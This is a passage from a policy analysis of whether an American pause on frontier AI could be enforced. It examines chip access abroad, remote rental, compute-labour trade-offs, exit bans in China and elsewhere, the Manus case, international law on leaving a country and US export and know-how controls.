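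Saudi Arabia's 58 data centres had a combined capacity of 290.5 megawatts in 2024, according to Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, which is less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 alone can draw. Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund backs, planned to open two 100-megawatt sites in early 2026 with a first batch of 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. Those chips also need American approval.

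The countries that researchers named most often in the 2019 survey have less computing power. Britain, Germany and Japan play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Norwegian site in the table has 30 megawatts and room to double, according to Nscale's *AI Infrastructure*. But a capable country can train a large model on a modest cluster. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion weights on no more than 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days, CNAS reports. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold.

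China is the only destination whose chips the United States couldn't largely cut off, but American decisions still affect how much computing power it has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in one year would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

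Chinese developers can train large models on Chinese chips. The software for those chips, however, is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. An American who joined a Chinese lab would share scarce chips with colleagues who already wanted more.

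These figures cover existing chips, but the stock is growing very fast. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times the capacity of the Malaysian site. If the world's stock grew from 50 million H100-equivalents to 130 million in another year, and a tenth of the new chips went to countries that welcomed halted labs, those countries would gain 8 million, more than the five frontier labs were using for all purposes at the end of 2025. They would need data centers to house the chips, but the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So unless the United States also controlled where new chips went, a lack of computing power would not hold back researchers and firms that left during an American pause for long.

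### Renting chips without moving

Researchers can use computers in another country without moving there. ByteDance's engineers are mostly in China, but the company planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Those chips are equivalent to more than 80,000 H100s, about as much computing power as all of Horinger.

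Until recently, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, did not treat renting out computing power as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give the bureau power over remote access.

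On 16 November the bureau issued its own rule. It covers users who get computing power from overseas data centres without receiving the chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Some cloud operations now need a licence, and the rule extends chip export controls to five more countries, including Brazil (Radar Digital, *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers*, 2026). The rule mainly targets China (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

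To stop work from moving to chips abroad, an American pause would have to reach the people who rent the chips or the companies that supply them. An engineer in San Francisco who rents chips in Johor, Malaysia, is still within reach of American courts. If she moves to London and rents the same chips from Oracle, an American company, the government can order Oracle to refuse her. If she rents them from a Singaporean company, the United States has to rely on the conditions it set when it allowed the chips to be exported, and on the company's wish to buy more.

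So halted work might do best split between countries. A team could live in London, where visas are quick and former colleagues are nearby, and train its models in Malaysia. The number of chips in Britain would then badly understate what the team could do from there. Both governments would have to tolerate the arrangement, though, and the team could lose access to its computers even if its members kept their visas.

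### How far people can make up for missing chips

A team that gets only a tenth of its former compute won't necessarily do only a tenth of its former work. It can choose its experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and spend longer thinking about the results. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, which gives the output that a combination of inputs can produce. A simple one for AI research is:

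output = [½K^r + ½L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the team's compute and L is its number of researchers, each as a fraction of what the team had before it moved. The two inputs have equal weight here, which is an assumption. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, researchers and compute are like drivers and taxis, and extra drivers are no use without more taxis. When σ is above one, extra people can make up for much of the missing compute. (At exactly one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

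Suppose a team moves abroad and gets a tenth of its former compute. The table shows its output compared with before, first if everyone moves and then if only half do:

| σ | Everyone moves | Half the team moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 32% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 17% |
| Close to 0 | 10% | 10% |

When σ is low, the number of people who move hardly matters, because access to chips limits output. A government would gain almost nothing by persuading half the team to stay, but it could nearly halve the team's output by halving its access to chips.

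The earlier worked example assumed that a tenth of frontier staff moved and worked at half their former productivity, which gave a leakage of 5 per cent. If each of them had only a tenth of the compute, their productivity would be slightly less than half even in the most favourable row of the table, and the leakage would be between 1 and 4.6 per cent.

Nobody knows the value of σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers can replace each other, labs should have bought much more compute per employee, and they did. The resulting estimate was 2.58, a value at which the two are good substitutes.

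Whitfill and Wu then measured compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. They did this because the best models had grown so much that testing an idea at close to full size took far more chips in 2024 than in 2016. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, but labs hadn't replaced experiments with people. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

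Both estimates rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the data are guesses. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a serious problem for the second estimate because it makes the number of experiments a lab has enough compute to run constant. The first estimate has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so much.

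Which estimate is more relevant probably depends on what the emigrants want to do. To beat the best existing model, a team has to check that its ideas work at close to that model's size. A team looking for a better training method can do more with small experiments, especially if it can predict from them how the method will work at full size. Most frontier work involves some of both, so it seems reasonable to guess that a tenth of the compute would produce 20 or 30 per cent of the output, but this is only a rough guess.

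### Ways around a shortage of chips

More efficient methods would gradually reduce the computing power emigrants need. At the rate Barnett cited for computer vision, a team could match the old frontier with a tenth of the computing power after about two and a half years. But much of that progress came from people at labs with plenty of chips, and it might slow if those labs stopped.

Claims that small models have caught up also deserve some suspicion. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many weights. One of its examples is a hard school mathematics test from 2025, but Stanford HAI's own chart shows an Olmo 3 model scoring 78 per cent on that test and Grok 4 about 93. The Olmo score is impressive for such a small model but still far below Grok 4's.

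A team could also skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Many governments already do this. Of the 25 state-backed model projects that disclosed their starting point, 14 used Meta's Llama, according to CNAS. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and an experienced team could close part of that gap with further training. The team might get close to the frontier with a few thousand chips, but it would still need large amounts of compute to go beyond it.

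A large training run doesn't have to fit inside one building. Google already trains across several data centres, according to analysts quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. If others learned to do this, several mid-sized foreign sites could together replace a large one. But Google owns its sites and the fast links between them. A lab that moved abroad would have to rent from several owners and persuade them to connect their clusters, and any one of them could pull out.

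Smuggling is the clearest evidence that chips get past the controls on them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Still, the central estimate is less than half the computing power of Colossus 2, and many buyers took two years to accumulate that much. A start-up in Toronto that depended on smuggling would struggle to build a cluster large enough for a frontier training run.

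Labs' spending is evidence against antra's argument that capabilities research needs few chips. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of its models. A lab that could learn the same things with a few hundred chips would presumably not pay for more. Some valuable ideas come from theory and small tests, but a pause on large training runs would do little to stop people from working on those in any country, including their own.

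### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do part of the research themselves, and this changes who would need to move. Whitfill and Wu describe a lab's workforce as:

researchers = people + (A × inference compute) ÷ c

Inference compute is the compute used to run finished models, c is the compute needed to run one automated researcher at the start, and A measures how much more efficient the algorithms have become since then. The formula assumes that an automated researcher can fully replace a human one. That isn't true of all research yet, but a team needs fewer people as automated researchers become able to do more of the work.

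As an invented example, suppose 20 people abroad rent 10,000 H100-equivalents and use half of them to run automated researchers, each of which needs ten. That gives them 500 automated researchers and leaves 5,000 H100-equivalents for experiments. Only the 20 people would need visas. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the rent would be about $175 million a year, which a well-known founder could probably raise.

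Now suppose they can get only 1,000. They have 50 automated researchers, so their workforce falls from 520 to 70, and their compute for experiments falls to 500. Both inputs are now between 10 and 14 per cent of their earlier levels, so output falls by about as much, whatever the value of σ. A team of 520 humans that lost nine-tenths of its compute would keep its whole workforce and might keep up to 46 per cent of its output. Automation therefore makes emigration matter less and compute matter more.

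The value of σ also affects how dangerous a small exiled lab could become. Better algorithms would let it run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers might find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and research labour can't easily replace each other, this loop stops because the lab can't run enough experiments. It could continue only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, to a degree that they think implausible. If the two are good substitutes, the loop could speed up without any new chips, so limiting the lab to 10,000 chips might slow it at first but not prevent it from accelerating later.

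Later work hasn't resolved this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several constraints that could weaken the loop, including shortages of human labour, data, and compute for experiments or training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves its other uses to future research, so it can't show what would happen to a lab short of chips for experiments.

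The team would also need a strong model to do the research. It could download an open one, pay for access to a closed one if American companies could still sell to it, or steal the weights of an unreleased one. If a pause left existing models on sale, labs could look for customers who appeared to be using them for halted research, but debugging training code for that research looks much like other programming. Cloud companies might spot halted research more easily, since few new customers rent 10,000 chips.

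## Exit restrictions that states have placed on researchers

A shortage of chips limits what researchers can do after they leave, but a government could also try to stop them from leaving. An exit restriction either bans a person from going abroad or requires them to get permission first. China now places such restrictions on some of its AI researchers. It wants to keep their knowledge from the United States while they continue their work, so its experience is only a partial guide to what would happen if a government used exit restrictions to enforce a pause.

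### How a government keeps someone in the country

Most restrictions start with a list of names, because a border officer can't tell by looking that a traveller trains large models. The system flags a listed name when an officer scans the passport. This works well in a country that checks everyone on the way out, as China does, but the United States has no routine passport check for people who drive into Canada or Mexico.

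A government or an employer can also hold a researcher's passport and release it for approved trips. Employers are well placed to do this because they know who works on what. But a researcher with a second nationality may be able to leave on another passport.

Where researchers need approval to travel abroad, they must give officials a destination, a purpose and a return date. They can still go to conferences and on holiday with approval, but they might not come back. Some governments therefore require relatives to get permission too, which allows officials to let a researcher travel while keeping her children at home.

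Many countries can ban individual suspects from leaving during an investigation, often with time limits. In South Korea, for instance, the justice minister can generally stop a suspect from leaving for up to a month at a time. Officials may also use such a ban as a bargaining tool and lift it once the person has done what they want.

States impose some restrictions without a written order. A company that needs licences or permission to list its shares may hold its staff's passports because an official suggested it. This takes the government almost no effort, and the employee has no official decision to appeal.

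### China's limits on AI staff

China has long restricted private trips by senior officials and by state executives with access to confidential information, according to The Business Times' *China tightens travel curbs for citizens deemed potential tech security threats* (2026). Restrictions on staff at private AI firms came later, and nearly everything known about these restrictions comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

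The first reports appeared in March 2025. Nover (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal story, wrote that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had warned AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. This was advice rather than a formal ban. The officials reportedly feared that these people would reveal China's progress in AI, or that the Americans would detain them as leverage in negotiations.

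DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports soon after the release of R1, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

By May 2026, the limits had spread to private firms. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to restrict travel by people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anyone the agencies considered strategically important needed approval before going abroad. The Next Web reported that employers were also collecting passports, on the grounds that the work might expose staff to state or commercial secrets. Some firms called this company policy and others called it government guidance, but no court reviewed it in either case.

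The State Council, China's cabinet, then published new border rules on 31 July. These took effect on 15 September, and because the text is public, this part of the story doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | Length |
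|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | Central government departments, or the person's home province | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | Central government departments, including commerce | No limit stated |

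The third ground matters most for AI. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a law firm's briefing for multinational companies, also points out that this ground has no time limit. It doesn't mention a conviction, and the danger need only be possible. Under Article 6, officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban. But they can withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport.

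*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a commentary from CISTEC, Japan's centre for trade controls, interprets Article 4 of China's new exit and entry rules as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security, even if they haven't broken an export rule. That reading seems slightly too broad, because the text requires a breach of some regulation, though "other regulations" could cover a great deal. China's 2013 exit law already let central departments stop anyone who might endanger national security from leaving, so the new rules may change officials' powers less than the headlines suggested.

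An engineer who asks to attend a conference in Vancouver hasn't violated anything, so officials who require travel approval presumably rely on secrecy rules, employment contracts or informal pressure.

No exit ban on export-control grounds seems to have become public by early December. This is weak evidence that officials haven't imposed one, since they can keep a ban secret. Before the rules took effect, China's internet regulator said publicly that they were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026).

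In late September, people familiar with the matter said that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must now also get Beijing's approval for even a short trip abroad (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone already under restriction. The sources expected officials to add more names over time.

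### Manus, a company that had already left

The founders of Manus had moved to Singapore before China stopped them from travelling. Their company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched Manus, an AI agent for multi-step tasks, in March 2025. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley fund, invested in the company. That July, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and its team out of China, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

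Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). China said in January that it would investigate whether the purchase was legal.

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two founders of Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times.

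On 27 April the same agency prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement that gave no reasons and did not name Meta. The deal had apparently closed by then, since Manus's website described the company as part of Meta. Meta said it had complied with the law.

Undoing the deal took about four months. At the start of June, Manus's staff lost access to Meta's internal data systems, and Meta told its own employees not to start new projects on Manus (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Later that month, early Chinese investors were planning to pay Meta the full $2 billion (Lianhe Zaobao, *消息：中国投资者计划以20亿美元回购Manus*, 2026). By early September, Manus was independent again, with its founders in charge (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

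The founders' bans ended at around the same time. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift them. According to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, regulators had told Manus that they would leave its business alone once it had separated from Meta, and Xiao had told staff that he would soon be back in Singapore. In October a source told Lianhe Zaobao that both men were free to travel. Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September, which supports the source's account of him, but there is no similar confirmation for Ji.

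The bans lasted about half a year and stopped two people from leaving, while most of the company's employees were in Singapore. They probably gave officials a strong bargaining position, because the founders had an obvious reason to want the deal undone quickly. But the effect of the bans is hard to separate from that of the April order. Meta also had its own reasons to give way, since about a tenth of its 2024 revenue came from China, mostly from companies advertising to customers abroad.

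China could stop the founders from leaving only because they went to Beijing when the agency summoned them. Nobody has reported why they went. They may have expected an ordinary meeting, or thought that refusing would put relatives, colleagues or the deal at risk. If they had stayed in Singapore, China could still have prohibited the purchase, but it would have needed Singapore's help to hold them.

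China's power over people who have left therefore depends on what they still have in China. A founder with parents in Wuhan, Chinese investors and a subsidiary in Beijing has a lot to lose. The same would be true of an American who moved a halted lab to London but kept a house, shares and customers in California. A French engineer who left San Francisco and went home to Paris would have much less to lose.

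Reversing the deal also couldn't erase anything Meta's engineers had learned. They had about five months between the announcement and the data barrier to study how Manus worked. A pausing state that pursued an exiled lab this way might recover the company only after much of its know-how had spread.

Some of the work did return to China. In October Manus raised more than $500 million, mainly from investors in China, at a valuation of $4 billion. It advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, though its international headquarters stayed in Singapore. Other companies seem to have reacted to what happened to Manus. The Next Web reported in May that several Chinese AI start-ups, including Moonshot, were considering moving their legal registration back to mainland China.

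### Soviet exit visas and the diploma tax

The Soviet Union restricted departures far more broadly. Every citizen who wanted to emigrate needed an exit visa, and applicants typically had to provide an invitation from a relative abroad and a reference from work. Employers therefore learned of the plan before the state had made a decision, and many applicants lost their jobs. Officials often refused people who had worked with secrets, sometimes many years after the work ended. Rejected applicants became known as refuseniks.

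In August 1972 the Soviet government added a charge for emigrants with higher education, soon known as the diploma tax. Officials justified it as repayment for free schooling. It fell mainly on Jews who hoped to move to Israel. The charge ran to thousands of roubles and rose with degree level. At an average wage of about 130 roubles a month, someone who owed 10,000 roubles would have needed more than six years' pay to cover it.

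In response to the tax, US Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal fee for it. Soviet officials stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still considering the proposal. The measure became law in January 1975, and the Soviet Union responded by rejecting a trade agreement with the United States.

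The pressure had more effect on the tax than on the visas. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, rose to 51,000 in 1979, and fell below 1,000 by 1984. These changes followed relations between the two governments more closely than they followed any change in the law.

Trading partners might also object to a pausing state's exit restrictions, although most would treat limits on a short list of AI staff very differently from a ban on a whole people leaving. The United States would be in an awkward position, because the Jackson–Vanik amendment is still in force for a few countries. An American fee for departing researchers would look a lot like the charge on emigrants that Congress meant the amendment to punish.

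The refuseniks also show that a state can waste scientists by refusing to let them leave. Some physicists who had lost their posts met for seminars in Moscow flats because no institute would have them. That is a pure loss for a country trying to win a technology race. A state that paused AI development would lose less, since it wants frontier work to stop, but it would still do better to employ these people in safety research than to leave them unemployed.

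### Narrower rules in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan restricts travel by some technology staff, but only to mainland China. Under a 2022 amendment to its law on relations with the mainland, people who work on "national core key technologies" with enough government funding must get approval before they go. The rule normally applies for three years after they leave the job, and violators can be fined between NT$2 million and NT$10 million (very roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000). Taiwan's first list of these technologies, in December 2023, had 22 entries, including the manufacture of advanced chips.

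An engineer under this rule can fly to California without permission, so the rule does little to disrupt ordinary careers. But she can also meet a Chinese recruiter in Tokyo, which makes the rule easy to get around. It doesn't cover engineers at private firms without the government funding.

South Korea mostly regulates the technology and the company that owns it. A firm that developed a listed technology with state money needs approval before it exports the technology or sells itself to a foreign buyer. If China had applied such a rule to Manus before the sale, it might not have needed to stop anyone at the border or reverse the sale.

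South Korean companies can also make agreements with designated specialists that limit their moves to foreign competitors for a time after they leave. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries, an employer that suspects a leak can ask the government for a specialist's travel records. Specialists can still go abroad freely, but the agreements restrict whom they can work for there, which is much closer to what a pausing state would care about.

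### Whom a ban keeps, and whom it drives away

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many researchers China's limits have kept in the country. The Business Times expected the family rule to have a chilling effect on the technology sector, which is plausible. But a fall in foreign trips wouldn't show how many of the people who stayed had wanted to emigrate.

A restriction can also make people leave sooner. China's approach may force specialists with international ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, according to a Bloomberg analysis recounted in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). A 24-year-old who isn't yet important enough to be restricted can still take a job in Singapore, but she may lose that chance if she stays until she leads a team. Even someone who expects to be happy at home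 might leave to avoid a small risk of being unable to later.

Some researchers abroad who would otherwise return to China, as ten of the Carnegie group did, may hesitate if they would have to hand over their passports.

An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out the benefit. Suppose a country has 1,000 frontier researchers, and each year 20 emigrate and 30 others return from abroad. After five years it has 1,050. If it instead announces an exit ban, 50 researchers might rush out before the ban starts, with nobody leaving after that. If the ban also cuts returns from 30 a year to 20, the country still has 1,050 researchers after five years, the same number as without the ban, even though it has restricted all of them.

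The rush to leave before an exit ban depends heavily on how much warning people get. China began with quiet requests to a small number of people, who had little time to react. Congress would debate a ban in public for months, and researchers could leave during that time, as a few billionaires left California before the date that would determine who counted as a resident for the wealth tax.

Exit restrictions also make it harder for researchers to work with foreigners. The Next Web describes this as a drawback for China, whose academic AI research has benefited from international collaboration. It could also hinder a pause, because safety researchers in different countries need to compare results, and an agreement between governments would need experts who can visit each other's labs. Researchers and experts could still do this work if officials approved their trips quickly.

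### From protecting a lead to enforcing a pause

A DeepSeek researcher who can't travel freely still has a frontier AI job, with chips and colleagues. Under a pause with exit restrictions, an American researcher would lose both that work and the right to look for it abroad, so she would have more reason than the Chinese researcher to leave and to resent being stopped.

Employers would also behave differently under a pause. DeepSeek presumably doesn't want rivals to hire its staff, so it has its own reasons to hold their passports. A halted American lab might want its best team in London, so the government couldn't rely on the lab to hold passports or report suspicious travel, and would have to do more of the enforcement itself.

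Exit restrictions under a pause would also have to cover more destinations. China is mainly worried about researchers going to the United States, and Taiwan about researchers going to China. If the purpose of a pause is to stop frontier training everywhere, a researcher who moves to Britain or Canada is also a problem, and a government could hardly describe a move to Canada as a national security threat without offending Canada.

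A US exit ban would be even harder to apply to foreign staff than to citizens. China's new grounds for exit bans apply to its own citizens, who make up most of its AI workforce, whereas a large share of America's AI researchers come from China. If the United States stopped Chinese citizens from going home, China could retaliate by stopping Americans from leaving China. If the United States exempted foreigners, the ban would miss many of the people who could most easily resume the work in China.

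Finally, a travel ban does not stop researchers from sharing what they know remotely. A researcher in San Francisco who is barred from leaving the country can still explain a training method to a lab in Singapore by video call, unless another law prohibits it.

### The right to leave

Most states have promised to let people go. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, says that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". The United States ratified the treaty in 1992, as have nearly all the countries a researcher might consider moving to. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. (The Soviet Union ratified it in 1973 and went on refusing visas.)

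Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may pass a law restricting the right to leave a country only when this is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The restriction must also be consistent with the treaty's other rights, including the ban on discrimination. A government that believed frontier AI could kill large numbers of people could reasonably cite national security.

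A state with a good reason to restrict departure must still meet other conditions. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained them in its General Comment No. 27 of 1999. A restriction must be capable of achieving its purpose and be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and the harm to the person must be in proportion to the interest it protects. The law must set precise criteria and can't give officials unlimited discretion. The Committee said, for example, that a state can't stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, which closely fits the situation of AI staff.

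The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Bartik v Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked with secrets at a state design bureau and wanted to visit his sick father in Germany, but Russia refused him a passport for five years after he resigned. The court said he could have passed on what he knew without going abroad or meeting anyone, so keeping him in Russia did little to protect it. That reasoning is stronger now that most researchers work online. The judgment doesn't bind the United States, where domestic law on passports and speech would matter more.

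A list barring every frontier researcher in the country from leaving would probably fail these tests. It would stop thousands of people who had no plan to resume the halted work, and a government could protect the same interest less intrusively by prohibiting the work or controlling access to chips. China's export-control ground for exit bans at least requires a breach of some rule, but it sets no time limit and allows secret bans, which would be hard to defend as proportionate.

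Supporters of a strict ban could reply that the danger is far greater than in any earlier case, and that holding a team for a year could be proportionate if its departure might bring a catastrophe closer. The treaty also lets a state suspend this right in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, if the state officially declares the emergency and does only what the situation strictly requires. But the state would still have to show that holding the team would make a real difference, which is difficult if the team's methods can spread abroad without it.

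An exit ban would be much easier to justify if it applied to one engineer whom the police suspected of copying model weights, particularly if a judge reviewed it every month and it ended with the investigation. But the weights might already be abroad by the time the police applied for the ban.

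## Legal limits on sharing know-how and working for foreign labs

A country that pauses AI development could also let its researchers leave but make it a crime for them to continue the paused work abroad. Such a law is a know-how control, a legal limit on sharing technical knowledge with foreigners or working for them. An engineer could still travel abroad or work for a bank in London, but she couldn't help a London lab train a frontier model.

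The United States already has several laws that limit how Americans can share know-how with foreign organizations or work for them. It wrote these laws mainly for weapons, nuclear power and advanced chips, and an American could join almost any foreign AI lab today without breaking them. But Congress could adapt them for a pause. In 2022, one of them forced Americans in China's chip industry to decide whether to give up their work.

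### Five American rules

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Longest prison term | Would it stop an American from joining a foreign AI lab today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Anyone who shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States | Showing, explaining or teaching it without a licence | 20 years | No |
| US-persons rule (15 CFR 744.6) | Citizens and green-card holders anywhere, American companies, and anyone in the United States | Knowingly supporting certain weapons or military-intelligence work, or supplying advanced Chinese chip factories | 20 years | Only if she knew the work might help such a programme |
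| Nuclear assistance rule (10 CFR Part 810) | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Helping a foreign nuclear programme without authorisation | 10 years, or life if the aim was to help a foreign country | No |
| Secrecy order on an invention | The patent applicant and others who know of the order | Disclosing the invention | 2 years | No, but she couldn't disclose that invention |
| Limits on former intelligence staff | People who held certain intelligence posts | Working for a foreign government, or a company it controls or largely funds | 5 years | Only if she had held such a post and the lab had such a backer |

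Under the U.S. Code, the 20-year maximum is for people who willfully break the export rules. For other violations, the government can impose a civil fine of $374,474 (as of January 2025) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*.

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of nationality. Green-card holders and people with protected status, such as refugees, don't count as foreigners, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. *Deemed Export*, a staff guide from the national laboratory SLAC, explains that a release can be a conversation, a look at a design or hands-on training. An engineer in California who describes a controlled design to an Indian colleague has therefore exported it to India.

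Prosecutors have enforced limits on sharing knowledge with foreigners. J. Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, got four years in prison for letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students see data from an Air Force drone project. He was charged under arms-export law, which has a similar rule.

But this kind of control applies before a foreign researcher learns something, so it would do little about people who already know how to train frontier models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), a person who "retains knowledge" of technology received lawfully before a new control began doesn't need a new licence for it. An older version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also treated applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a release of technology. An engineer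 could therefore have exported technology just by using her US experience in a job abroad. The bureau dropped that wording in 2016.

The US-persons rule is a better model for a pause, because it restricts the work itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars US persons without a licence from supporting nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the forbidden work. Employment is also easier to detect than the exchange of ideas between colleagues, because investigators can find evidence of it in payrolls, visa records and lists of authors.

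The rule also binds anyone physically in the United States, so a version written for AI would cover a French engineer in San Francisco who worked remotely for a lab in Singapore. It would stop binding her when she went home to Paris, unless she had a green card.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can't add AI research to the rule on its own, because Congress listed the activities it may control. These were mostly weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, according to the bureau's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Congress later widened the list to include foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. The bureau proposed using that wider power in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), but had not made the proposal part of the rule by August 2026. Even if it had, the rule would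 not cover an ordinary commercial lab in London. Congress would have to pass a new law that named frontier AI development and stated plainly that it applied abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only within the United States.

The Department of Energy's rule on nuclear assistance is close to what a pause would need. Nobody under American jurisdiction may help to produce special nuclear material, such as enriched uranium, in another country without authorisation. The department gives a general authorisation for many kinds of civilian work in a list of trusted countries, but anyone who wants to help China's programme must apply individually. In 2017 a court sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, an American citizen, to two years in prison for recruiting American nuclear experts to help a Chinese state power company without permission. A pause law could use the same structure,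 with a general authorisation for work in countries that had joined the pause.

Secrecy orders would be much less useful. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. However, a lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files a patent application for it, so there is no application for a secrecy order to cover.

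The limits on former intelligence staff followed a scandal over Americans who worked for a hacking operation in the United Arab Emirates. In 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Congress then barred people who had held certain intelligence posts from working for any foreign government for 30 months after leaving, and later barred them permanently from working for China, Russia and a few other countries. Most AI researchers have never held such a post, but the federal charters in the superintelligence bill could require new staff to accept a similar limit when hired.

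### What happened when a rule reached Americans in Chinese chip firms

On 7 October 2022 the US government extended the US-persons rule to work that supported advanced chip production in China. The change is the closest test of whether people would obey a ban on foreign AI work, because it applied to skilled staff who had already settled and found good jobs abroad.

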